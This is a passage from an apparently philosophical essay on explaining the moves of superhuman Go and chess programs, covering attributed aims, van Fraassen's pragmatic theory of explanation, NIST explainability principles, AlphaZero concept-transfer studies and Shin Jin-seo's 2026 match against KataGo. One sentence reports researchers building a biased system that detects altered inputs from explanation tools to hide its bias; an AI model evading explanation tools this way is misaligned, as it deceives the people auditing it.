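So "it was trying to win" has content, but it explains the result of a game much better than it explains a move. AlphaGo was trying to win with every move it made, including its mistakes in the fourth game. Someone who asks why it played P10 rather than a more usual move wants to know what set P10 apart, and the aim of winning doesn't distinguish the two moves. Adding that AlphaGo believed P10 gave it the best chance does single out P10, but it only restates the outcome of the search and leaves open why AlphaGo believed it. To be useful, a purpose has to be more specific than winning and less specific than the move, like building up the centre or giving up a group to gain the initiative.

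### Unstated premises and sacrifice plans

Park had already looked for reasons of this kind in a 2018 paper, which proposed reading each move in Go as an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. For example, "She's a doctor, so she went to medical school" leaves out the premise that doctors go to medical school. AlphaGo's invasion of the corner against Fan Hui might then be read as "this destroys White's territory, so Black should play it", with the unstated premise that White has no good counterattack.

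Park drew on Fabio Paglieri and John Woods, who held that enthymemes, or arguments with unstated premises, depend more on parsimony (saving effort) than on charity (filling the gaps to make the argument as good as possible). After working through Fan Hui's commentary on the Seoul match, he concluded that AlphaGo's moves consistently fit the parsimony view, while Lee Sedol seemed to waver between the two. He also credited AlphaGo's victory to its superior handling of these exchanges.

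This relies heavily on Fan Hui, who had to work out what the moves were for. A person who leaves out a premise can usually state it when asked, but AlphaGo can't, and another commentator might complete the same argument differently. Park's readings look more promising as hypotheses about the game. Whether White has a good counterattack doesn't depend on why AlphaGo chose its move, and a player can investigate by trying the counterattack.

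In another 2018 paper, Park asked what makes something a good strategy in Go. He gave three marks: not every game contains one, it has to interact with tactics, and it can tolerate some inconsistency. He also suggested asking *when* a strategy exists instead of what it is, to follow how players form, assess and revise it. He and three co-authors then asked whether AlphaGo has strategies. They were especially interested in AlphaGo Master's games against itself, which often included very large sacrifices. Park sees no difficulty in principle in calling these strategies. He reports that the hardest part was deciding when each one began and ended.

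We can ask a human player when she thought of a plan, but AlphaGo Master searches again at every move, and nothing in that procedure marks when a plan starts. Suppose Black loses a large group at move 90 and wins through what it gained elsewhere. At move 71, the principal variation first included this loss. It dropped the loss at move 75 and included it again from move 81. The plan might have started at move 71 or move 81, or at move 63, when Black first left the group undefended. The starting point matters if we want to explain Black's move 77 as part of the plan. The end of the plan is no easier to find, since Black may keep benefiting from the exchange until the last stone.

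The program was playing against itself, so it also chose White's capture of the stones, and the exchange fits a plan of White's as well as one of Black's. It may simply have been a trade that the program rated as about even for both sides. Park admits that his question leads to the even harder one of how to understand trades in Go generally.

### What an attributed aim should predict

People easily read human motives into the result of a search. When AlphaGo was ahead, it sometimes played moves that looked slack because they gave away points. A person who played them might be careless or merciful. The game designer Frank Lantz recalls drawing "almost a moral" conclusion from these moves, that it's enough to win by a little. He also explains in *Go Lives* that AlphaGo played them because it maximised its chance of winning, not its margin. Shin Jin-seo made a similar mistake when he took an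 odd opening move by KataGo as an attempt to exploit him.

Besides, several aims fit almost any single move, and the program may have no state that corresponds to any of them. The best reply is that we should accept an aim as an explanation only if it predicts moves that nobody used in coming up with it. To test this fairly, researchers would write down rival aims in advance, find positions where these favour different moves, and then run the program on those positions. For example, suppose a program is well ahead and has two reasonable moves.

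| Move | Chance of winning | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 99% | 2 points |
| Ambitious | 95% | 10 points |

If the program only wants to win, it should play the solid move, and if it wants to win by as much as possible, it should play the ambitious one. It might also want both. If each extra point is worth *w* of winning chance to the program, the two moves are equally good when

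$$0.99 + 2w = 0.95 + 10w$$

which gives *w* = 0.005. A program that values a point at more than half a percentage point of winning chance should choose the ambitious move. An exact solver could supply endgames in which several moves win by different margins, so that the test wouldn't depend on the program's own estimates.

AlphaGo's slack moves suggest that it would choose the solid move. KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, explains in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that KataGo aims to maximise a quantity called utility, which combines winning or losing with the score. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that this is why KataGo is no longer slack. Here the aim corresponds to something in the program, and researchers could change the weight on the score and check whether KataGo's choices change as predicted.

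Explanations that cite the program's beliefs can be tested in the same way. Morse also said that KataGo entered a complicated corner sequence in its second game against Shin thinking that he would find it hard, when he had memorised it. But by Morse's account, nobody tells KataGo that its opponent is human. It should therefore play the same way against a copy of itself, and attributing a belief about Shin to it adds no predictions to those we can already make from "it prefers complications when it is behind".

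KataGo's handicap mode, by contrast, works rather like a belief that the opponent is weaker. Morse explains that KataGo learned it from games where one side ran many more simulations than the other, perhaps 800 against 50. With the mode on, KataGo should play more aggressive moves, including some that a good enough reply would defeat. Anyone can check this by switching the mode on and off in the same position.

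A program could pass such tests and still not meet Cummins's requirements for a belief. But his own examples show that different causes of the same habit lead to different behavior when the opponent or the settings change. The more varied the tests, the harder it is for a program to pass them all just by happening to behave as if it had the aim.

Someone might propose that the aim of Move 37 was to build up the centre. If so, KataGo, which also rates the move highly, should rate P10 lower when we first add stones that settle the centre, and it should rate other moves that build up the centre above their rivals. If the aim was instead to keep White's stones low on the right-hand side, changes in the centre should affect KataGo's rating of P10 less than changes on the right. Either aim would also have to predict KataGo's moves better than a description that mentions no aims, such as "it plays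 near the weakest stones". Since AlphaGo isn't available, these tests could at most reveal KataGo's aim.

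## Explanation as an answer to someone's question

A move could be explained by a derivation from the program's rules, a cause inside the network, the moves that would follow, or an aim. Each explanation would satisfy only some of the people who ask about the move. Van Fraassen (1980) builds a theory on this difference in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so people explain a fact only in reply to a particular question.

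The theory fits van Fraassen's doubts about inference to the best explanation (IBE). In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he argues that our interest in a question gives us a reason to use a theory that answers it, but no reason to think the theory is true. He later denies that an omniscient being would have a complete explanation of everything. If it had no particular interests, it would never ask why, so it would have all the information that any explanation could need but no explanation. Similarly, the full record of a KataGo search could help answer many questions, but it doesn't by itself answer the one a player has in mind.

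### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question by three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the topic, the fact that someone asks about. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. *R* is the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the person wants. A direct answer has the form "*P<sub>k</sub>*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic is true, that the other alternatives are false, and that *A* is true and is the kind of reason the person wants.

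Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit.

He illustrates the relevance relation with a father who asks why the porch light is on. His son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is cheeky if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but sensible if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. "Why that move?" is ambiguous in the same way. An engineer who asks it may want the visit counts, while a student wants to know what the move does.

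Some questions need correcting before anyone can answer them. Asking why Move 37 (P10) was better than every other move presupposes that it was, but KataGo rates other moves about as highly. We can still ask why AlphaGo chose P10 rather than one of those moves, or why P10 is a good move when teachers would have expected it to be bad.

A player who asks for the idea behind Move 37 also presupposes that there is one. According to van Fraassen, a question is in order unless what we already accept rules out every possible answer. Nobody has shown that the move has no idea behind it, so the player's question is in order, though it may have no answer.

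### One move with two contrasts

In an invented Go position, White threatens to kill a black group on the left side. The usual reply is to extend along the edge, which gives the group room to live. The program saves the group with a move towards the centre instead. It estimates that Black wins by 3 points after the centre move and loses by 1 after the edge move. If Black passes, White kills the group and wins by 10.

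| | Why the centre rather than the edge? | Why now rather than later? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | The usual reply | Leaving the group alone for a turn |
| What the alternative costs Black | 4 points | Up to 13 points |
| Good answer | The centre stone also reduces White's area at the top | White threatens to kill the group |
| Why the other column's answer fails here | The edge move also stops the threat | The stone could reduce White's area later too |

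Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call the 13 points the cost of passing. Waiting would probably lose Black fewer points than that, because Black would use the turn to play elsewhere and gain something there.

Both answers in the table are true, but each responds to only one of the two questions. A teacher who hears only "Why that move?" therefore has to guess which alternative the student is thinking of.

### Judging the answers

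Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones. He suggests asking how probable *A* is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer does better or makes *A* irrelevant.

An answer can favour the topic without making it probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, the answer lowers the topic's probability from 9.9% to 9%, but nine alternatives were just as probable before the answer and none is nearly as probable afterwards. This avoids a difficulty in Hempel's account, which allowed no explanation of improbable moves. We can cite Lee Sedol's skill to explain his move 78 as long as that skill improved the move's odds against its rivals, even if the move remained very unlikely.

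A change of context can also seem to reverse an explanation. In van Fraassen's story, a tower's shadow spoils a terrace. The owner says the tower's height explains the shadow, and that he made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. In a housemaid's version, the shadow explains the height, because he made the tower high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed.

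Strictly speaking, the owner's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, so the story doesn't show that effects explain their causes. Van Fraassen himself says that context only selects among factors that science already counts as relevant. "Because KataGo plays it" is still a bad answer to why a move is good, whoever asks, but it could be the right answer to why professionals have taken up a move they used to avoid.

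### What people want from an explanation

Psychologists have studied what people ask for and accept when they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on the subject and draws four main conclusions. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than all of them. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things as part of a conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the listener believes.

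These findings suggest that the win-rate graph, which shows each side's estimated chance of winning after every move, is a weak explanation. Suppose Black plays move 91 and Black's line drops from 62% to 41%. The player learns that the program rates the move as a serious mistake, and the list of candidate moves shows what it rated higher. But the screen gives only probabilities, and Miller reports that people find statistics unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. The graph is also the same for a beginner and a professional.

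In van Fraassen's terms, the graph supplies a topic and perhaps a contrast class, but no answer. The graph is still useful because a player who has just lost may not know which of 200 moves to ask about. A program that followed Miller's findings would then ask which move the player had wanted to make and show only the reply that defeats it. Researchers have begun to measure how well such contrastive explanations work in chess.

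Miller's survey deals mainly with everyday explanations of single events. It is better evidence of which explanations people find satisfying than of which ones help them play well. Miller also warns that the experts who know a system best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will help ordinary users.

### Explaining by exploring

Developers often assume that the system will produce an explanation and the user will receive it. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that users do much of the explaining themselves. They combine Peirce's remarks on abduction into a process of five steps:

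1. The user notices something surprising.
2. The user thinks of one or more possible explanations.
3. The user judges how plausible they are.
4. The user settles on one, at least for now.
5. The user applies it to further cases, which may overturn it.

They compare this with a looping model of how experts make sense of a situation. The expert's first idea determines what they look at next, and what they find may change the idea.

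A player might use KataGo to explore the purpose of the centre move. She first guesses that it helps a second weak group on the right. She adds stones on the screen to make that group safe, but KataGo still ranks the centre move above the edge move. This surprises her, so she looks again and notices White's large area at the top. When she adds black stones that already reduce that area, KataGo switches to the edge move. She now has a better hypothesis, that the centre move serves to reduce White's area, and she can test it in other positions.

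Hoffman and colleagues call the whole process abduction, although its later steps are closer to IBE. Whatever the process is called, they advise building systems that people can question repeatedly. They quote the AI researcher Roger Schank, who thought telling people an answer was often a waste of time because they learn by constructing it. They also describe a training program that had people list several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, to keep them from looking only for confirmation.

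The player still has to think of the right hypothesis, which is the hard part for a move like Move 37. She can use KataGo to test her guess about White's area, but KataGo doesn't provide the guess.

### Explanation and understanding

A player can hear a correct explanation without understanding it. According to Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, she must also see how the explanation accounts for the fact, in a way that lets her draw new conclusions. Stuart distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is roughly the grasp of a correct explanation, and objectual understanding is the grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on each other. People have pragmatic understanding if they have the skills to manipulate a system reliably to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills.

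Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Good eyesight is an ability, but having it doesn't mean someone has understood anything. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays has a skill, because she acquired it through deliberate practice and can control how she uses it. Stuart argues that, at least in science, people can't grasp explanations without skills of this kind.

On this account, a student who can only repeat the explanation that the centre stone reduces White's area doesn't yet understand the move. To understand it, she would have to find similar moves in other positions and notice when they won't work. A professional who finds such moves because they "feel right" has pragmatic understanding but may have no explanation to give.

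*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig) adds a distinction between understanding how a model works and understanding what it has learned. A Go player mostly wants the second. She would like to know what KataGo has learned about weak groups, even if she never finds out how the network stores it.

It's less clear whether a program could receive an explanation. Park contrasts explainability as such, which ignores the audience, with explainability in use, which has the form "*x* explains *y* to *z*". AlphaGo might explain its 156th move to a human opponent with win-rate graphs. Park also imagines Leela explaining a middle-game sacrifice to Fine Art, another Go program.

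Suppose Leela sent Fine Art its evaluations of the sacrifice, and Fine Art then began to find similar sacrifices in new positions. This seems to fit Park's formula. Stuart would say that Fine Art had gained an ability but no understanding, because programs aren't responsible for what they learn. He takes that premise from the majority view among philosophers of AI without arguing for it. In a note, he considers dropping the responsibility requirement but objects that calculators and telescopes would then count as understanding too. This objection seems hasty, since a calculator doesn't get better at new problems after receiving information about an old one. Whether Leela explained anything to Fine Art depends on whether explanation requires understanding in Stuart's sense or only an improvement that carries over to new positions.

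### Four principles for explainable AI

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, provides a widely applicable test for AI systems that are supposed to be explainable. Such a system must satisfy all four of the following principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Does KataGo satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Yes |
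| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | For some moves and some players |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | Yes, for the record of its search |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Only in part |

The first principle is easy to satisfy, because the explanation doesn't have to be correct or intelligible. KataGo's evaluations, visit counts and principal variation are enough.

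The second depends on the audience. A developer may understand the visit counts, while a player needs a principal variation that ends in a position she can judge. One way to measure understanding is to have people predict what the system will do. Nobody can predict all of a superhuman program's moves without a machine's help, but researchers can ask an easier question, such as how its choice would change if the position changed slightly. The player who added stones at the top was making that kind of prediction.

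The third principle applies to the explanation rather than the decision, so a system can explain a bad move accurately. The search record is accurate, but it doesn't explain the network's evaluations. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found a few components that cause the network's judgement of ladders, but nobody has done this for a move like Move 37.

The second and third principles often conflict. The accurate record means little to most players, and the strategic accounts they can use may not reflect how the program chose. Phillips and colleagues recognise this conflict and allow simpler explanations for less expert audiences. A neuroscientist similarly gives less detail to students than to colleagues.

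A win rate isn't enough to satisfy the fourth principle. A win rate of 58% shows that the result is uncertain according to the program, but not whether the position is familiar enough for the program to evaluate accurately. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird identification system that reports when a photograph is too blurry. KataGo ranks moves even in strange positions. It has to choose a move in a match, but a program for study could warn the player instead.

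### Garrett's pessimism

Garrett concludes that a Go program is unlikely ever to satisfy all four principles. He observes that AI models generally become harder to explain as they become more accurate, and cites AlphaGo and KataGo as prime examples.

One reply is that researchers haven't tried very hard to explain these decisions. Björnsson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, writes that work on chess programs pursued playing strength and neglected the ability to explain moves. That has begun to change. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) studies how to build explanations into programs that combine learned models with search. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, 2023) extracts patterns of interaction between stones from a Go program's value network so that people can learn from them. This shows that the lack of explanations is partly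 due to neglect, but not that further work would explain every move.

A better reply is that people don't satisfy the principles either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own decisions and found these explanations largely unreliable. People often decide first and find reasons afterwards. In some experiments, they gave reasons for choices they had never made. Experts have particular trouble putting their reasons into words, because much of their skill has become automatic.

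A Go teacher's account of why she played a move may fail the accuracy principle, yet her students can still learn from it because they mostly use it as a claim about the game. If she says that the stone reduces White's area, this can be true and useful even if she played the move out of habit.

Garrett may be right that no Go program will satisfy the four principles, but people could still explain many of a program's moves in the sense that players care about. This reply helps less with the most puzzling moves, where neither the program's output nor any teacher can explain what the move does.

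### Satisfying but false answers

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that a false answer may satisfy the person who asked. *The Pragmatics of explanation (2016)* describes the realist view that van Fraassen opposes, on which explanations capture real causal connections. A realist would say that an answer that gets the causes wrong explains nothing, even if it satisfies the person who asked.

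Van Fraassen can agree with much of this. In his theory, anyone who answers "because *A*" claims that *A* is true, and we evaluate the answer first by how probable *A* is. But he judges that probability by what the people in the conversation already accept, and they may be wrong. In March 2016, most players accepted that pressing from the fifth line was a poor trade. If one of them had asked why AlphaGo played P10, "because it made a mistake" would have seemed a likely and satisfying answer.

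The natural remedy is to require that an explanation be true as well as suited to its audience. Miller emphasizes what people prefer but insists that truth still matters, and Stuart defines explanatory understanding as grasping a correct explanation. Phillips and colleagues make accuracy a separate principle because a clear explanation can still misdescribe the system.

They also report that people can exploit tools for explaining AI. Such tools often alter an input slightly and measure how the output changes. Researchers have built a biased system that detects these altered inputs and treats them differently, so that the tool's explanation hides the bias.

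An explanation of a move, though, can be accurate about the game or about KataGo. "It reduces White's area at the top" could be true of the game even if nothing in KataGo's network corresponds to it. It would then correctly explain why the move is good, but not why KataGo chose it. The accuracy principle covers only why KataGo chose the move, so anyone who explains moves to players also needs to check what they say about the game.

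A player can also discover a false belief about the game more easily than a false belief about why KataGo chose the move. She will probably lose points when she relies on the first, but the second may not make her play any worse, so she may never find out that it is false.

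## Whether people can learn the ideas behind superhuman moves

A player who learns something true about the game from a program should play better afterwards, and researchers can measure whether she does. They have trained grandmasters on the calculations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and compared millions of professional Go moves from before and after AlphaGo's victory. People have improved, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned ideas, because a player can also improve by memorising good moves or by developing a feel for positions that she can't put into words.

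### Where the extra skill lies

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) names three possible sources of superhuman skill: computing power, new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. A student might be able to learn the last two, but not computing power. The paper treats Move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

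The Go teacher Nate Morse is less hopeful about Go. He told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, reads out sequences at least as well as KataGo, but that the program is better at judging the positions where the sequences end. A professional may be unable to tell which of two very different lines is better when one wins by 8 points and the other by 7. Programs beat people mostly because people make errors of this kind, some as small as a fifth of a point. If Morse is right, much of the gap between KataGo and a professional comes from the program's greater accuracy over a great many positions, and no single idea would close it.

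Studies of chess networks give some support to both views. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may just be turning the position into a choice of move, as Leela's last layers seem to do.

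### Extracting something to teach

In October 2023 two groups posted methods for extracting teachable knowledge from a game program. Zhou's method measures how stones work together in the value network of a Go program. Suppose that adding one black stone raises the network's estimate of Black's chances by 3 percentage points, adding another raises it by 2, and adding both raises it by 9. The interaction between the stones is the extra 4 points. The aim was to give players knowledge they could verify, instead of intuitive commentary that may only sound right.

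Such measurements refer directly to stones on the board, but there are many of them, since just ten stones form 1,013 different groups of two or more. A player would also have to work out what accounts for the 4 points, and in which other positions the same two stones would be worth as much.

Schut and colleagues, whose preprint is dated eleven days after Zhou's, looked for something more general and then tested it on people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights on the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. To find one, they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers in some position and compare it with a clearly worse line from the same search. They then solve

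$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *v* is the list of weights, *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>* is the same for the worse line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. (A list of zeros would also meet the condition, so the method has to exclude it.)

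Suppose the layer had only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 1, 5 | 3, 2, 2 |
| After two moves | 4, 2, 6 | 5, 2, 1 |

Giving all the weight to the third activation works, because 5 is more than 2 and 6 is more than 1. The first activation fails after two moves and the second fails after one. The third therefore marks something the preferred line has more of, though we can't tell from the calculation what it is. One real layer has 16,384 activations, and the same weights have to work against several worse lines that branch off at different points. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

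The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, so they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The first stage checks whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is then tested on the rest. Students improved much more after training on a concept's examples than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

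The second filter checks for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

An idea that passes the novelty filter is rare in recorded human games, but it may not be new to people. A grandmaster may know a plan and avoid it because it is too risky to play with little time on the clock.

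### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four of the world's best chess players, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

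| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The extra move looks wasted, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

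That explains well why the bishop move is good, but the concept is also supposed to cover other positions, including one where White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept loosely, as using tactics to improve the placement of the pieces, and admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions share. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and may have learned the concept without anyone, including the researchers, being able to say precisely what it is.

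The result should be treated with caution, mainly because the paper describes no control group of players. When the students were networks, the researchers compared the concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the same comparison would have been useful with the grandmasters. The grandmasters had missed three quarters of the first puzzles, often by choosing a natural move, and anyone who had just seen that would be more suspicious of natural moves in the next set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that players this experienced do so anyway. The low scores on the first puzzles weaken that argument.

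The study is also small. The players improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error for this mix of gains and losses can't be below about 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

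### Professional Go since 2016

Studies of professional Go have far more data but much less control over what people learned. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the professional's. If KataGo's move gave 55% and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

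The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Before superhuman programs, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.1 points, so professionals had become better at choosing new moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, cites another study of Go that found an improvement of about two percentage points in less than two years, with much larger gains among younger players.

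The 2023 study used KataGo to evaluate moves, and KataGo is also one of the programs that professionals study with, so some of the rise could come from players copying its mistakes along with its good moves. This probably explains little of the rise, because KataGo is much stronger than the players.

Professionals seem to have learned little from just watching a superhuman program play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) made a similar comparison for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, using the program Leela Zero to evaluate them. Play barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it improved clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and players could see its evaluations and the variations it expected. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve.

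The paper concludes that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because Leela Zero's release also gave every professional a superhuman opponent and a way to check any move in any position. Evaluations and variations are also not reasons. Morse describes using KataGo to look for reasons himself. He predicts that a different move will score half a point better, finds that it scores 3 points worse, and tries to work out what was wrong with his theory.

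Memorised openings could explain part of the improvement. In the 2020 study, players improved in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain between moves 51 and 140. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since 2017, and suggests that players copy the program's solutions and keep using them. The 2023 study tested whether memory could explain all of the improvement.

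| What the researchers examined | Result | What memory might still explain |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice | Quality rose here too | Players may have memorised another program's choice, or KataGo's second choice |
| Moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had become new | Quality rose here too | A memorised corner sequence can appear on a board that is new as a whole |
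| Replies to an opponent who had just left KataGo's preferred line | Quality rose here too | Players may have studied the common deviations |
| New moves, after adding 600,000 moves by a program to the older games | Players still left known sequences earlier | The added games may not contain the lines that players had studied |

Together these results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole games from the first move. They are weaker evidence against players having memorised corner sequences. Such a sequence can run for dozens of moves, and a player can use it in any game where the corner position matches, regardless of the rest of the board.

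Morse gives an example that is more like an idea. He thinks the main lesson from the programs was that a player can break off almost any corner pattern early if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. Players had expected to spend their time copying the programs' new patterns. A teacher can state this lesson in a sentence, and a student can apply it to patterns that no program has shown her. She still has to judge when another move is more valuable, and KataGo is much better at that than people are.

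Professional play also seems to have changed beyond the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* follows professional games from 1980 to 2026 through their first 200 moves and measures how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens in others. Since 2016 professionals have left more of these dependencies unresolved, which brings their games closer to those of the programs. Greater skill alone can't explain this, because stronger amateurs have fewer unresolved dependencies than weaker ones. But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. People also still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, whereas the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

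Whatever professionals have learned, most of the programs' advantage remains. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap that large, a human would win about one game in 1,600.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 tested what the best human player could do against a program he had studied for years. He played Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move, a lead worth about 18 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that KataGo could not calculate during his turns. The results below come from 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026), 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) and 권.

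| Game | Date | Result for Shin Jin-seo | How he played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Lost by resignation | Too cautious at first, then too aggressive |
| 2 | 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | Began with a long memorised corner sequence |
| 3 | 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | Kept the game simple |

In the first game, KataGo's first stone approached one of Shin Jin-seo's corners from unusually far away. By Morse's account, Shin took this to mean that the program was playing to exploit him and not choosing its best moves. KataGo's handicap mode was off, but the guess was reasonable, since that mode does favour such moves and Morse also thought at first that it was on. Shin defended against tricks that KataGo wasn't playing, felt he had to make up for it, and started a fight in the centre that he lost.

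He was wrong about why the program chose the move. This affected his play because he used his explanation to decide how far to trust KataGo's later moves. The distant stone had the same effect on the board whether the mode was on or off.

For the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences in Go. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it fills a large part of the board, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had learned the right answers from KataGo itself, according to Morse, so the complications did not put him at a disadvantage.

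He needed to understand why the sequence as a whole suited a player with a lead and a stronger opponent, but not why each move in it was good. The reason is a fact about the game and would hold against a stronger human too. Understanding it was only part of what he needed. He said afterwards that in the middle of the game he thought he was losing, until he calmed down and found the right move.

The third game had no large fight, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The human player's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 11.5. Morse thinks the player gave up some of those 7 points deliberately, to reach simpler positions where KataGo's better judgement would matter less.

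Lantz sees the match as a return of strategy at a higher level, in which a player uses his knowledge of how the program selects moves. He is partly right, since Shin Jin-seo planned around what KataGo does well. But the one time Shin acted on a specific belief about why KataGo had chosen a move, he was wrong and it hurt him. His wins came from preparation, accurate reading and a sound plan for protecting a lead, none of which required him to explain KataGo's puzzling moves.

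An earlier discovery shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo and found that KataGo misjudged certain positions in which one group surrounded another. People could easily learn to exploit this weakness, and those who did knew something important about how KataGo chooses moves but learned almost nothing about good Go. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says the weakness played no part in the match.

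### What better play proves

The improvement in professional Go shows that people can learn some of the skill of superhuman programs and use it in competition, which counts against the view that this skill is entirely inaccessible to us. But the players may have improved through memorization, a trained feel for positions, or ideas they could explain to someone else, and we can't tell which from their higher scores alone.

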